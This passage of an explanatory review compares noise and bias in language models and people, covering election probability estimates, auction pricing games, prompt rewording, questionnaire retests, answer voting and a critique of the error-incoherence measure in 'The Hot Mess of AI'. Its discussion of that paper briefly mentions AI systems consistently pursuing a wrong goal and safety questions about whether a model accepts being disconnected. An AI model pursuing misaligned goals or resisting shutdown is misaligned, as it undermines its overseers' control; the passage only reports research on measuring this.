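However, GPT-5 could always see its last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it estimated Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, it could subtract Trump's from 100%. People also answered these questions close together and still contradicted themselves, so the difference between them and GPT-5 is real. But it doesn't show that GPT-5 would be coherent if it answered each question in a fresh run, as the models did in 2024.

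GPT-5 was less consistent about combined events. In 18.8% of its answers about two events both happening, it rated the combination as more likely than one of the events alone, which is impossible. People did this in 58.5% of their answers. GPT-5 runs with more of these errors also had more errors on "or" questions, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues see this as a sign that a single mechanism causes both errors. But both error rates depended strongly on which set of states a run covered, and this alone could produce much of the correlation.

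They also report that another model predicted people's election answers better than the Bayesian Sampler did. This other model uses mathematics from quantum theory and assumes that judging one event changes how a person judges the next.

A model's probability estimates can follow one rule of coherence and still break another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never rated a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts in 50 English test items. On a separate check of whether estimates move in the right direction as a dose increases, they got the order wrong in 29% and 33% of cases.

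### A large shift with little scatter

If the Bayesian Sampler is right, the same $N$ and $\beta$ should explain both the shift in an agent's average answers and the scatter of its repeated answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) published the figures needed to try testing this, though that was not their goal. They compared Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

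Each of their 160 items had three possible labels. In a typical item, one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers asked separately for the probability of each label, of its negation and of the other two labels together. Since exactly one label applied to each item, coherent answers must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for the other two forms.

They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from its scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token and from the probability it wrote out. The table compares the average answers with the Sampler's predictions for $N=5$ and $\beta=1$.

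| Statement | Coherent average | Bayesian Sampler | Jev | Qwen, next token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.43 | not asked |
| The label is not X | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Jev's averages closely match the Sampler's for two of the three forms, but not for the negated statements, even though "not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same thing here. The direction of Qwen's bias depends on how the researcher reads the probability. Its next-token probabilities are too low for every form, while its written probabilities are too high for the negated statements. Neither result fits a pull towards 0.5, which would raise the answers about single labels and lower those about negated statements.

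The Sampler also fails to match the scatter in Jev's answers. With $N=5$ and $\beta=1$, its repeated answers should have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 over most of the scale. When Li and colleagues sent each question to Jev a second time a few minutes later, the two answers differed by only 0.012 on average. The Sampler could produce so little scatter with hundreds of samples, but $\beta$ would then have to grow in proportion to keep the same shift. Its answers would still have to lie between 0.14 and 0.86, whereas some of Jev's were 0.01 or 0.99.

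Jev's repeat noise may have a different source from a chat model's scatter at a temperature of 1, because Jev does not write its answers token by token. Its bias is still much larger than its noise. On average, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation was 0.064 away from 1, about five times the gap that repeat noise would produce. Averaging Jev's two answers to each question reduced the gap only to 0.063.

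## Models and people on the same decision and survey tasks

Studies that give people and language models the same task differ on which is noisier. The models varied much less than people in a pricing game but more than people on personality questionnaires. The results conflict partly because the studies measure different things, and several of the human figures are not occasion noise.

### Setting prices in an auction

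In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet play two business games that people had played in earlier experiments. All three models are now several generations old.

In the main game, the player is a seller who offers one item in each of 60 rounds and sets a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, from 0 to 100. Simulated buyers then bid. The winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher, and if no bid reaches the reserve price, the seller earns nothing. The seller knows in advance whether there are 1, 4, 7 or 10 buyers. Each model played as 40 sellers, with the age, gender, race and field of study of 40 human players. Each prompt included the results of all earlier rounds, and the models had to reply with only a number.

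| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) | Equally likely prices with that entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 5.08 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.43 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.8 | 2.92 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 8.2 | 2.96 | 7.8 |

One bit of entropy equals 0.69 nats. In the second game, players ordered newspapers for 30 rounds without knowing demand. The standard deviation of orders was 61 for people and 21 for GPT-4o.

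These numbers don't measure how noisy any one person was. The standard deviations pool 2,400 prices, from 40 sellers over 60 rounds. If half the sellers always charged 10 and the other half always charged 50, the pooled standard deviation would be 20 even though no seller's price ever changed. Feng and colleagues describe the entropy as an average over rounds, so it seems to measure how much the 40 sellers differed from each other within a round, which is mostly level noise and pattern noise.

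The pooled figures also include variation from sensible reactions to the game. People charged more when there were more buyers, and this correlation of 0.42 accounts for roughly a sixth of the variance in their prices. The share is larger for GPT-4o, which charged about 2 on average when there was one buyer and so must have averaged about 21 otherwise. This difference accounts for about half of the variance in its prices.

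An earlier version of the paper comes closer to measuring variation within a person, because Feng and colleagues calculated the entropy of each seller's prices separately. Only a quarter of the people had an entropy below 2 bits, while the models rarely exceeded 1.2. But a seller with a fixed price for each of the four possible numbers of buyers has an entropy of 2 bits. Most people varied more than that. Some of the extra variation must be noise, and some probably comes from experimenting with prices or reacting to the last round's profit. The game can't separate these, because no person faced the same round twice with the same history.

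The models did repeat the game. Feng and colleagues ran every configuration three times and found correlations above 0.99 between the runs. If two runs share a systematic part and each adds independent noise, the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{\text{systematic variance}}{\text{systematic variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

A correlation of 0.99 implies that noise makes up 1% of GPT-4o's variance of 137. The standard deviation of its run-to-run noise may therefore be only about 1.2, a tenth of the 11.7 in the table. This assumes that the correlations compare individual sellers, because averaging over 40 sellers would hide most of the noise. The experiment has no comparable figure for people.

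### Steady prices and good prices

Feng and colleagues call the models' pricing rational and profit-maximizing. That is doubtful for GPT-4o, at least when there is only one buyer. In the distribution of buyers' limits that the instructions describe, which averages 25, the chance that a buyer will pay at least $r$ is $1-(r/100)^{1/3}$. The expected profit from a single buyer is therefore

$$r\left(1-\left(\frac{r}{100}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

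which is highest at a price of about 42, where it is 10.5. A price of 2 earns 1.5. With more buyers the best reserve price is still 42, but it matters less because the buyers bid against each other. That is why average profits were so similar, at 33 to 35 a round for the models and 33 for people.

Consistent prices therefore need not be rational. An observer who applied the Boltzmann choice rule to GPT-4o's prices would infer a large $b$ from their steadiness. The observer would then have to explain the low price as a preference, such as for a sale at almost any price, when it may just be a stable mistake. If the observer pooled the human prices, the rule would instead treat lasting differences between people as errors and give everybody a $b$ that is too small.

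Feng and colleagues suggest that the models' answers vary little because of training on human preferences, which can make answers less diverse, and decoding methods that favour likely tokens. Their own checks are evidence against decoding as the main cause. Prices were similar at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, so most of the concentration must already be in the model's probabilities.

The models can produce more varied prices. When GPT-4o received a person's first 30 rounds and had to continue in the same style, the standard deviation of its prices rose to 21.9 and their entropy to 4.62 bits, without a change in temperature. Both figures are close to the human values. Each of the 40 continuations followed a different person, so the pooled figures include differences between people.

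### Reacting to small changes

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, which summarizes the same research for businesses, adds that models' answers change sharply after small changes in a situation, often more than people's do. The published experiments don't support this comparison. The largest changes came when the researchers told the models what attitude to take towards risk, and only the models received these instructions.

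| Average reserve price | No instruction | "Risk-seeking" | "Risk-averse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 82 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 41 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 63 | 31 |

When told to seek risk, GPT-4o charged an average price of 82 and sold its item in only 8% of rounds. That is a very large reaction, but the instruction was a substantial change, and we don't know how the 40 people would have responded to it. More surprisingly, when told to be cautious, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet charged more than they had without any instruction, although a cautious seller should charge less to be surer of a sale.

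The number of buyers was the only condition that changed for both people and models, and people reacted to it more over most of the range. The human average rose steadily from 15.5 with one buyer to 39.5 with ten. The models' averages rose between one buyer and four, then stayed between 20 and 26.

Models may still be more sensitive than people to presentation on other tasks. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports on research in which changing how options were presented affected models much more than people. But assumptions about people need testing too. Researchers had found that models do surprisingly well on a task even when the instructions are irrelevant, and some took this as a sign that models don't behave like people. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues also gave irrelevant instructions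 to people, who ignored them and did well too.

### Rewording the instructions for both

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same varied instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in a text. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants. The variants included typing errors in the answer labels, a different label order, synonyms for the labels, and a request for a confidence score. Ten people labelled each text under each instruction. Five open models, from Falcon3-7B to LLaMA-3.3-70B, labelled each text 100 times at a temperature of 0.6.

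The researchers compared the answers under each variant with those under the basic instruction, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. The divergence averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Taken at face value, these averages mean that people were more sensitive to wording than models were.

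Li and colleagues rightly don't read it that way. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task, so every comparison is between two different groups of ten people, whose answers would differ somewhat even if the instructions were identical. If half of all people find a text offensive, the difference between the shares who say so in two random groups of ten has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. For two sets of 100 model runs with the same 50/50 split, it is 7 points. Much of the 0.32 is probably due to chance.

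The better evidence is how much the divergence changes from one variant to another. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. Mixtral-8x7B's divergence was 0.48 when the offensiveness labels were in reverse order and 0.10 when the researchers only added the word "or" to the list. The human figures were 0.32 and 0.31. But replacing the emotion labels with synonyms changed people's answers about as much as the models'. The human divergence rose to 0.44, and the models' values were between 0.35 and 0.48. Synonyms can differ slightly in meaning, so a change in the answers is reasonable.

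In statistical tests, 8 of the 18 superficial variants significantly changed people's answers too, including those with reversed labels in the offensiveness task and misspelled labels in the emotion task. But the tests treat all answers as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts. If one group happens to include two unusually strict people, they shift the results for every text they rated, which can look like an effect of the wording.

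This study supports the idea that models react more than people do to irrelevant features, at least for the fairly small models it tested. It doesn't show whether models are noisier than people, because nobody rated the same text twice.

### Questionnaires and retest correlations

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to people and models several times. The models' scores varied significantly more than people's, and rewording the items also changed the models' answers. The researchers conclude that a model's "personality" depends on its input and is not a lasting trait like a person's.

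This seems to contradict the auction results, possibly because the tasks differ. A model's answers might vary less about a price than about whether it "enjoys parties". People may also have looked steadier because they remembered their earlier answers. But two studies could disagree like this even if the underlying noise were the same, because psychologists usually measure stability with a retest correlation, while researchers who study models usually report the spread of repeated answers.

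Suppose four people take an extraversion test, scored from 1 to 5, on two occasions. A model answers the same test twice for each person, using a profile of that person.

| Profile | Person, first test | Person, second test | Model, first run | Model, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| D | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

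Every person's score changes by 0.4 between tests and every model score by 0.2, so the model is twice as steady. But the model's retest correlation is 0 and the people's is 0.92, because the correlation depends on whether the same people or profiles score high both times. The four people differ so much that a change of 0.4 barely affects their order, while the model's profiles are so alike that a change of 0.2 scrambles theirs.

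| Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Change between tests | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Retest correlation | 0.92 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of all eight scores | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The auction study reports the kind of figure shown in the last row. People appear seven times as variable as the model on that measure, but their scores changed only twice as much as the model's between tests.

A retest correlation can be converted into occasion noise if the study also reports how much people differ. In the formula above, the systematic variance is now the variance of people's lasting differences, so the noise variance is $1-r$ times the total. On a questionnaire with a retest correlation of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.8 points across people, the occasion noise has a standard deviation of

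$$0.8\times\sqrt{1-0.85} \approx 0.31$$

That is the number to compare with the standard deviation of a model's score over repeated runs. A model with a standard deviation of 0.2 would give steadier scores than these people, even though it would have no retest correlation if it always answered as itself.

Internal consistency, a common statistic for questionnaires, measures whether the answers to different items in one sitting fit together. It can't replace a retest, because a model's answers can fit together within each run and still change from one run to the next.

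### Stable answers that match the wrong people

Survey researchers also ask whether a model's answer matches the one a particular person would give. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used a dataset that pairs the answers of more than 2,000 people with GPT-4o's answers on their behalf. They calculated how much weight a survey should give the model's answers when combining them with human ones. The model's answers agreed fairly well with people's on average, yet the best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 questions. In a political survey with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was zero for 40 of 133. On divisive subjects such as vote choice and the war in Ukraine, the model often gave nearly the same answer for everyone.

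A model can be perfectly consistent and still match people's answers poorly. Suppose 60% of people usually answer "yes" to a question, 40% usually answer "no", and everyone gives their usual answer 90% of the time. Two answers from the same person then agree 82% of the time. If a model answers "yes" for everyone, its answers agree across runs 100% of the time but match only 58% of people's answers on a given day.

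Ye and Yoganarasimhan measure what remains to be learned from people as the "rectification difficulty" of a question. When model answers are plentiful and the survey uses them in the best way, this is

$$A = \text{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $Y$ is the human answer, coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $\rho$ is its correlation with the model's answer for the same person. In the example, the variance of $Y$ is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.24. A model that always says "yes" leaves all of it. A model that knew everyone's usual answer would reduce it to 0.09, and the survey would need only about 37% as many people for the same precision.

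Even that perfect model would be wrong 10% of the time, because people don't always give their usual answer. If they gave it only 70% of the time, two answers from the same person would agree 58% of the time and the model's error would triple to 30%. Models should therefore make more mistakes on questions that people answer inconsistently, even if the models' own answers are just as consistent on those questions as on others.

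A model's accuracy can also exceed retest agreement. The perfect model matches people's answers 90% of the time, while people match their own earlier answers only 82% of the time, because noise affects both of a person's answers but not the model's prediction. A model can therefore predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do without understanding people better than they understand themselves.

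### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would retest people on the same cases, as researchers did with fingerprint examiners and pathologists, and run the models repeatedly on those cases with one fixed profile. Switching among 40 profiles mixes a model's run-to-run variation with the effect of the profiles on its answers.

In games with feedback, such as the auction, two runs with different first-round prices produce different results, so the model faces a different case from the second round on. To compare answers to the same case, an experimenter could stop the game at round 30 and ask a model for its next price 100 times with an identical history. People can't relive a round, so the human version would need choices without feedback, with a few hidden repeats.

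Researchers also have to choose a temperature, because part of the run-to-run variation in a model's answers depends on it. It makes most sense to use the temperature at which people normally run the model and to report results at a few others.

To measure sensitivity to small changes, the experimenter has to subtract ordinary noise, which requires each person to see both the original and the altered version. Suppose people reverse 20% of their answers when a question is unchanged and 24% when its options are reordered, while a model reverses 4% and 16%. Reordering adds 4 percentage points for people and 12 for the model, so the model would be less noisy than people but more sensitive to option order, the combination the business summary describes. Reversal rates like these would establish it, but neither the auction study nor the rewording study includes human retests.

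## How much of a model's error is random

Suppose two language models each answer a question correctly in 40% of runs. The first gives the same wrong answer in all the other runs, while the second gives six different wrong answers, each in 10% of runs. If a program collects 40 runs and keeps the most common answer, it will be right about 10% of the time with the first model and 99% with the second. A record of which runs were right would look the same for both. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) points out that the benefit of such voting depends on which answers agree, and that accuracy alone generally doesn't determine it.

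Statisticians divide error into variance, which repetition can remove, and bias, which remains. Variance is the squared noise term in Kahneman's equation for mean squared error.

Goal inference depends on this division because the Boltzmann choice rule can account only for scattered errors, not consistent ones. For any positive $b$, the option with the highest utility is also the most common choice, so if an agent usually picks a worse option by mistake, the rule implies that the agent prefers it.

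### Voting over repeated answers

Developers have used voting to improve language models since 2022, when Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model answer each question 40 times, reasoning in writing before each answer, and kept the most common final answer. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the errors made with greedy decoding.

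| Model | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, vote over 40 runs | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 13% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 45% |

Wang and colleagues suggested that voting works because different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. This explanation also fits UL2's small improvement, since correct answers that rarely appear can't win many votes. On a task of joining the last letters of words, UL2 scored zero with both greedy decoding and voting.

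*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, with enough runs, a vote among them settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. If a model gives the correct answer in 10% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 60%, at least one of 40 runs will almost certainly be correct, but the vote will almost never select that answer.

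*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Voting over 64 answers raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But voting was less likely than a single run to give the correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

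Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most questions, because many of the losses are necessarily small. A model that answers a question correctly in 5% of runs can lose at most 5 percentage points on it, while one that is correct in 35% of runs can gain up to 65 points if its wrong answers are divided among the other options.

Qwen's accuracy after voting implies that its most common answer was wrong on roughly 63% of the questions. If the correct answer has the highest utility, no positive value of $b$ can produce this result. An observer using the Boltzmann rule would have to conclude that the model preferred the wrong answers, when it probably just didn't know the right ones. Even on the questions where each model's runs agreed most, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

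Voting also has less to correct in stronger models. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that a model that already solves 98% of a test needs only one run on most questions. It also cites an earlier method that stops drawing answers once they agree. That method used up to 7.9 times fewer runs and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

### How often wrong answers agree

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to remove by voting across repeated answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without reasoning first. The trained model is the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each version answered each of 1,171 questions from five tests eight times, at a temperature of 0.6.

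Althoubi calculated how likely two wrong answers to the same question are to match. If $n$ runs are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose five of eight runs are wrong. Three of the five give the same answer, and the other two differ from it and from each other. Then $C$ is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. If four of the five match, $C$ is 0.6.

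With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often on all five tests and for both model sizes. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, $C$ was 0.77 with reasoning and 0.65 without. It would have been 0.33 if the model had picked evenly among the three wrong options. On 500 maths problems with no fixed options, the same model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without.

Part of this difference could come from the questions, since a model that reasons gets fewer of them wrong, and those it still misses may have a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that each version had got wrong at least twice. The difference was in the same direction in all nine comparisons with enough questions, and its median fell only from 0.133 to 0.124.

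Despite this, voting helped the models that reasoned at least as much as those that did not. On the maths problems, a vote over eight runs removed 25% of a single run's errors for both groups. On the other four tests, it removed 16% of errors with reasoning and 9% without. A vote over eight runs therefore could not correct most of these models' errors.

Giving more weight to answers that the model seems confident about has not clearly improved on a simple vote. Wang and colleagues found no gain from weighting answers by their probability. Althoubi later tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations clearly beat the simple vote.

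### Variance as a share of total error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured bias and variance in order to ask how advanced AI systems will fail. A system that consistently pursues a wrong goal would produce errors with a large bias, while one whose failures serve no goal would produce errors with a large variance. Their main measure is error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance:

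$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)}$$

The sums are over the questions in a test. A value of 0 means every error is consistent, and 1 means none is.

The measure is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where an automatic test either passes (1) or fails (0). If a program written by the model passes a test with probability $p$, the average squared distance from a perfect score is $1-p$, and it divides into

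$$1-p = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Dividing the variance by the total error gives $p$. With many tests of equal weight, error-incoherence is the probability that a test that failed in one run will pass in another. Suppose one test passes in 80% of runs and a second never passes. The total error is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, the variance is 0.16, and error-incoherence is 0.13. It is low because most failures come from the second test, which fails in every run.

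Hägele and colleagues obtained at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all now superseded. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from ten prompts with different example questions, each run three times. The variance on these two tests therefore includes the effect of changing these irrelevant examples as well as run-to-run variation.

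The researchers sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and found that error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer reasoning. It was also higher on software repairs that took more actions. On safety questions without fixed options, where bias has no clear meaning, answers varied more as reasoning grew longer.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning.

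As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions, but became less consistent or changed little on the hardest ones. Gemma 3 followed the same trend on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

Two other experiments pointed more clearly towards incoherence. In one, researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. But the models decoded greedily, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated runs. In the other experiment, five people ranked 60 humans, animals, AI models and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group had ranked as more intelligent. These rankings are evidence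 about people's opinions more than about behaviour.

The researchers had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times, giving a probability for every option each time. When they averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers, the variance fell in proportion to the group size, as expected, and the bias stayed the same.

### Eight correct answers and one mistake

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with how error-incoherence treats multiple-choice questions. The paper's own experiment uses questions chosen because contradictory answers to them are hard to excuse, but an appendix re-analyses the scores behind the size trend.

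In those tests, the model's answer is a single letter. The scoring program assigns that letter a probability of 1 and the other letters 0. Its error is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct letter, which would be infinite for a wrong answer, so the program replaces each 0 with $\delta = 10^{-12}$. A correct answer then has an error of about 0, and a wrong one has an error of

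$$L = -\ln\delta \approx 27.6$$

Let $p_c$ be the share of runs with the correct answer and $p_m$ the share with the most common answer. The average error is $(1-p_c)L$.

To find the bias, the program averages the logarithms of each letter's probabilities over all runs and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. A letter chosen in a share $p$ of runs has an average logarithm of $-(1-p)L$. Rescaling raises every letter's logarithm by about $(1-p_m)L$, which brings the most common letter's probability close to 1. The correct letter ends up with a logarithm of $-(p_m-p_c)L$, and the bias term is minus this number. Subtracting it from the total error leaves the variance:

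$$\text{bias}^2 \approx (p_m-p_c)L, \qquad \text{variance} \approx (1-p_m)L$$

Error-incoherence for one question is therefore

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_c}$$

If eight of nine runs are correct and one is wrong, $p_m$ and $p_c$ are both 8/9, and the result is (1/9)/(1/9) = 1. If one run is correct and the other eight give the same wrong answer, $p_m$ is 8/9 and $p_c$ is 1/9, and the result is (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125. Graham and colleagues obtained the same two values by running the original scoring code on made-up answers.

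| Answers in nine runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 correct, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 correct, 8 with the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| 4 correct, 3 with one wrong answer, 2 with another | 0.997 |
| 3 correct, 3 with each of two wrong answers | 0.940 |

So a model that is right eight times out of nine gets a higher score than one that answers completely at random. In the first row, the rescaled average gives the wrong answer a probability of about 5 in 10 billion, even though that answer appeared in one run out of nine. The program therefore calculates almost no bias and counts the whole error as variance.

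The problem is smaller without logarithms, but it remains. Hägele and colleagues also used a version based on squared error, which would give 0.89 for the first row and 0.11 for the second. With two possible answers, this version always equals the share of correct runs, as it does for a single programming test.

These scores are a reasonable measure of how much of the error a vote would remove, since voting would correct the single mistake in the first row and none of the mistakes in the second. The scores are misleading as a measure of how much a model contradicts itself, because two runs are equally likely to disagree in both cases. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an earlier forum post, criticized Hägele and colleagues for blurring the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". Their conference abstract for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" alone, while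 another version of the paper uses the clearer "error-incoherence".

### What the re-analysis says about model size

The same problem affects totals over many questions. Under the approximate formulas, error-incoherence for a whole test is the number of runs that depart from the model's most common answer divided by the number of wrong runs. A question that a model always gets wrong adds only to the number of wrong runs. When a larger model learns to answer such questions, its error-incoherence can rise even though it changes its answers less often.

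Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer to four of ten questions every time and answers the other six correctly in 80% of runs. A larger model answers all ten correctly in 95% of runs.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 52% | 5% |
| Departures from the most common answer | 12% | 5% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 1.00 |

Squared error would give 0.18 and 0.95, so changing the formula would not remove the trend.

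Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the answers of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3: answer entropy, how often two runs disagree, how often runs depart from the most common answer, and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest, but the other four measures were lower for the largest model in every family. The results on GPQA were consistent with these.

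This removes most of the support for the claim that larger models become less coherent on hard multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show that a larger model's mistakes are more consistent, because the other measures also depend on accuracy. A model that answers nearly every question correctly will give mostly the same answers on each run. Althoubi's measure avoids part of this problem by comparing only wrong answers, but the experiment tested the effect of reasoning, not model size.

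Sohl-Dickstein, senior author on *The Hot Mess of AI*, had already called the relation between intelligence and incoherence "complex" in a forum reply to an earlier critic. He said that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent, and that incoherence clearly increased in two of the three experimental settings. Those two are the survey and the small models trained to imitate a procedure, and neither involves one-letter answers. He also accepted that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. His reply addresses other objections, not the one about one-letter answers.

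### What remains of the result on reasoning length

Graham and colleagues did not re-test the finding about reasoning length. The flaw they identified would tend to make that effect look smaller, because error-incoherence rises with accuracy in their examples and accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning. In the comparison within questions, long and short runs were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain much of that gap. The main analysis of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini also used probabilities for each option, not single letters.

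It is less certain that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may explain the link. Perhaps a short argument can support only one or two of a question's four options, while a long argument can make any of them seem plausible. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers, whichever model wrote them. Hägele and colleagues did not study the mechanism, so their data can't rule this out.

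The objection matters less for goal inference, which requires a description of how errors vary, even if their cause is unclear. If long runs scatter more than short ones at the same accuracy, a single value of $b$ can't describe both. Accuracy and scatter change together in a choice between two options under the Boltzmann rule, but with more options a model can give more varied wrong answers without giving more of them.

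Althoubi found that switching reasoning on made wrong answers agree more often. This seems to conflict with the results from Hägele and colleagues, but both patterns can occur together, because Althoubi compared answers with and without reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning by the same model. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. When the budget stayed the same, unusually long runs were less consistent, perhaps because the model had gone back and forth between answers.

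### Repeated mistakes and second guesses in people

The fingerprint retests provide a human figure of the same kind as error-incoherence. Examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions on a second attempt, so 70% of these errors did not recur, just as a model that fails a programming test can pass it in another run. If examiners always repeated their mistakes, the 70% would be 0.

Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues separated consistent from random errors in a simpler task in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016). People saw a series of tilted patterns and decided which of two categories the series came from. Each pattern was only weak evidence, so they had to combine several. Because the researchers knew how they had generated the patterns, they could calculate the best possible answer to each series.

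Drugowitsch and colleagues also showed people the same series more than once. If someone departs from the best answer on 20% of series because of a fixed habit, such as giving too much weight to the last pattern, they will make the same mistake both times on each of those series. If the departures are random and equally likely on every series, both answers will depart from the best one on only 4% of series. The two-thirds that the researchers attributed to randomness can be compared directly with a model's error-incoherence only if the model does the same task, because the share of variance depends on how hard the task is.

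For numerical guesses, the benefit of repetition depends on how far apart the guesses are. If two guesses have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, averaging them reduces the squared error by

$$\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{e_1-e_2}{2}\right)^2$$

Suppose the true value is 30 and someone guesses 40 and later 60. The squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. The average guess is 50, which has a squared error of 400. Averaging the guesses therefore reduces the squared error by 100, the square of half the distance between them. It does not reduce an error that both guesses share, such as the pull towards 0.5 in the Bayesian Sampler.

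Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, tested this with 428 people and eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they asked half the people to guess again immediately and the other half three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, even though the second guesses were less accurate than the first.

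Averaging a person's first guess with an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging it with another person's guess. When the second guess came three weeks later, the improvement was about a third as large. One person's guesses differ only because of occasion noise, while two people's guesses also differ because of level noise and stable pattern noise. The three-week result therefore suggests that occasion noise accounts for roughly a third of the variance among people's guesses about the same question.

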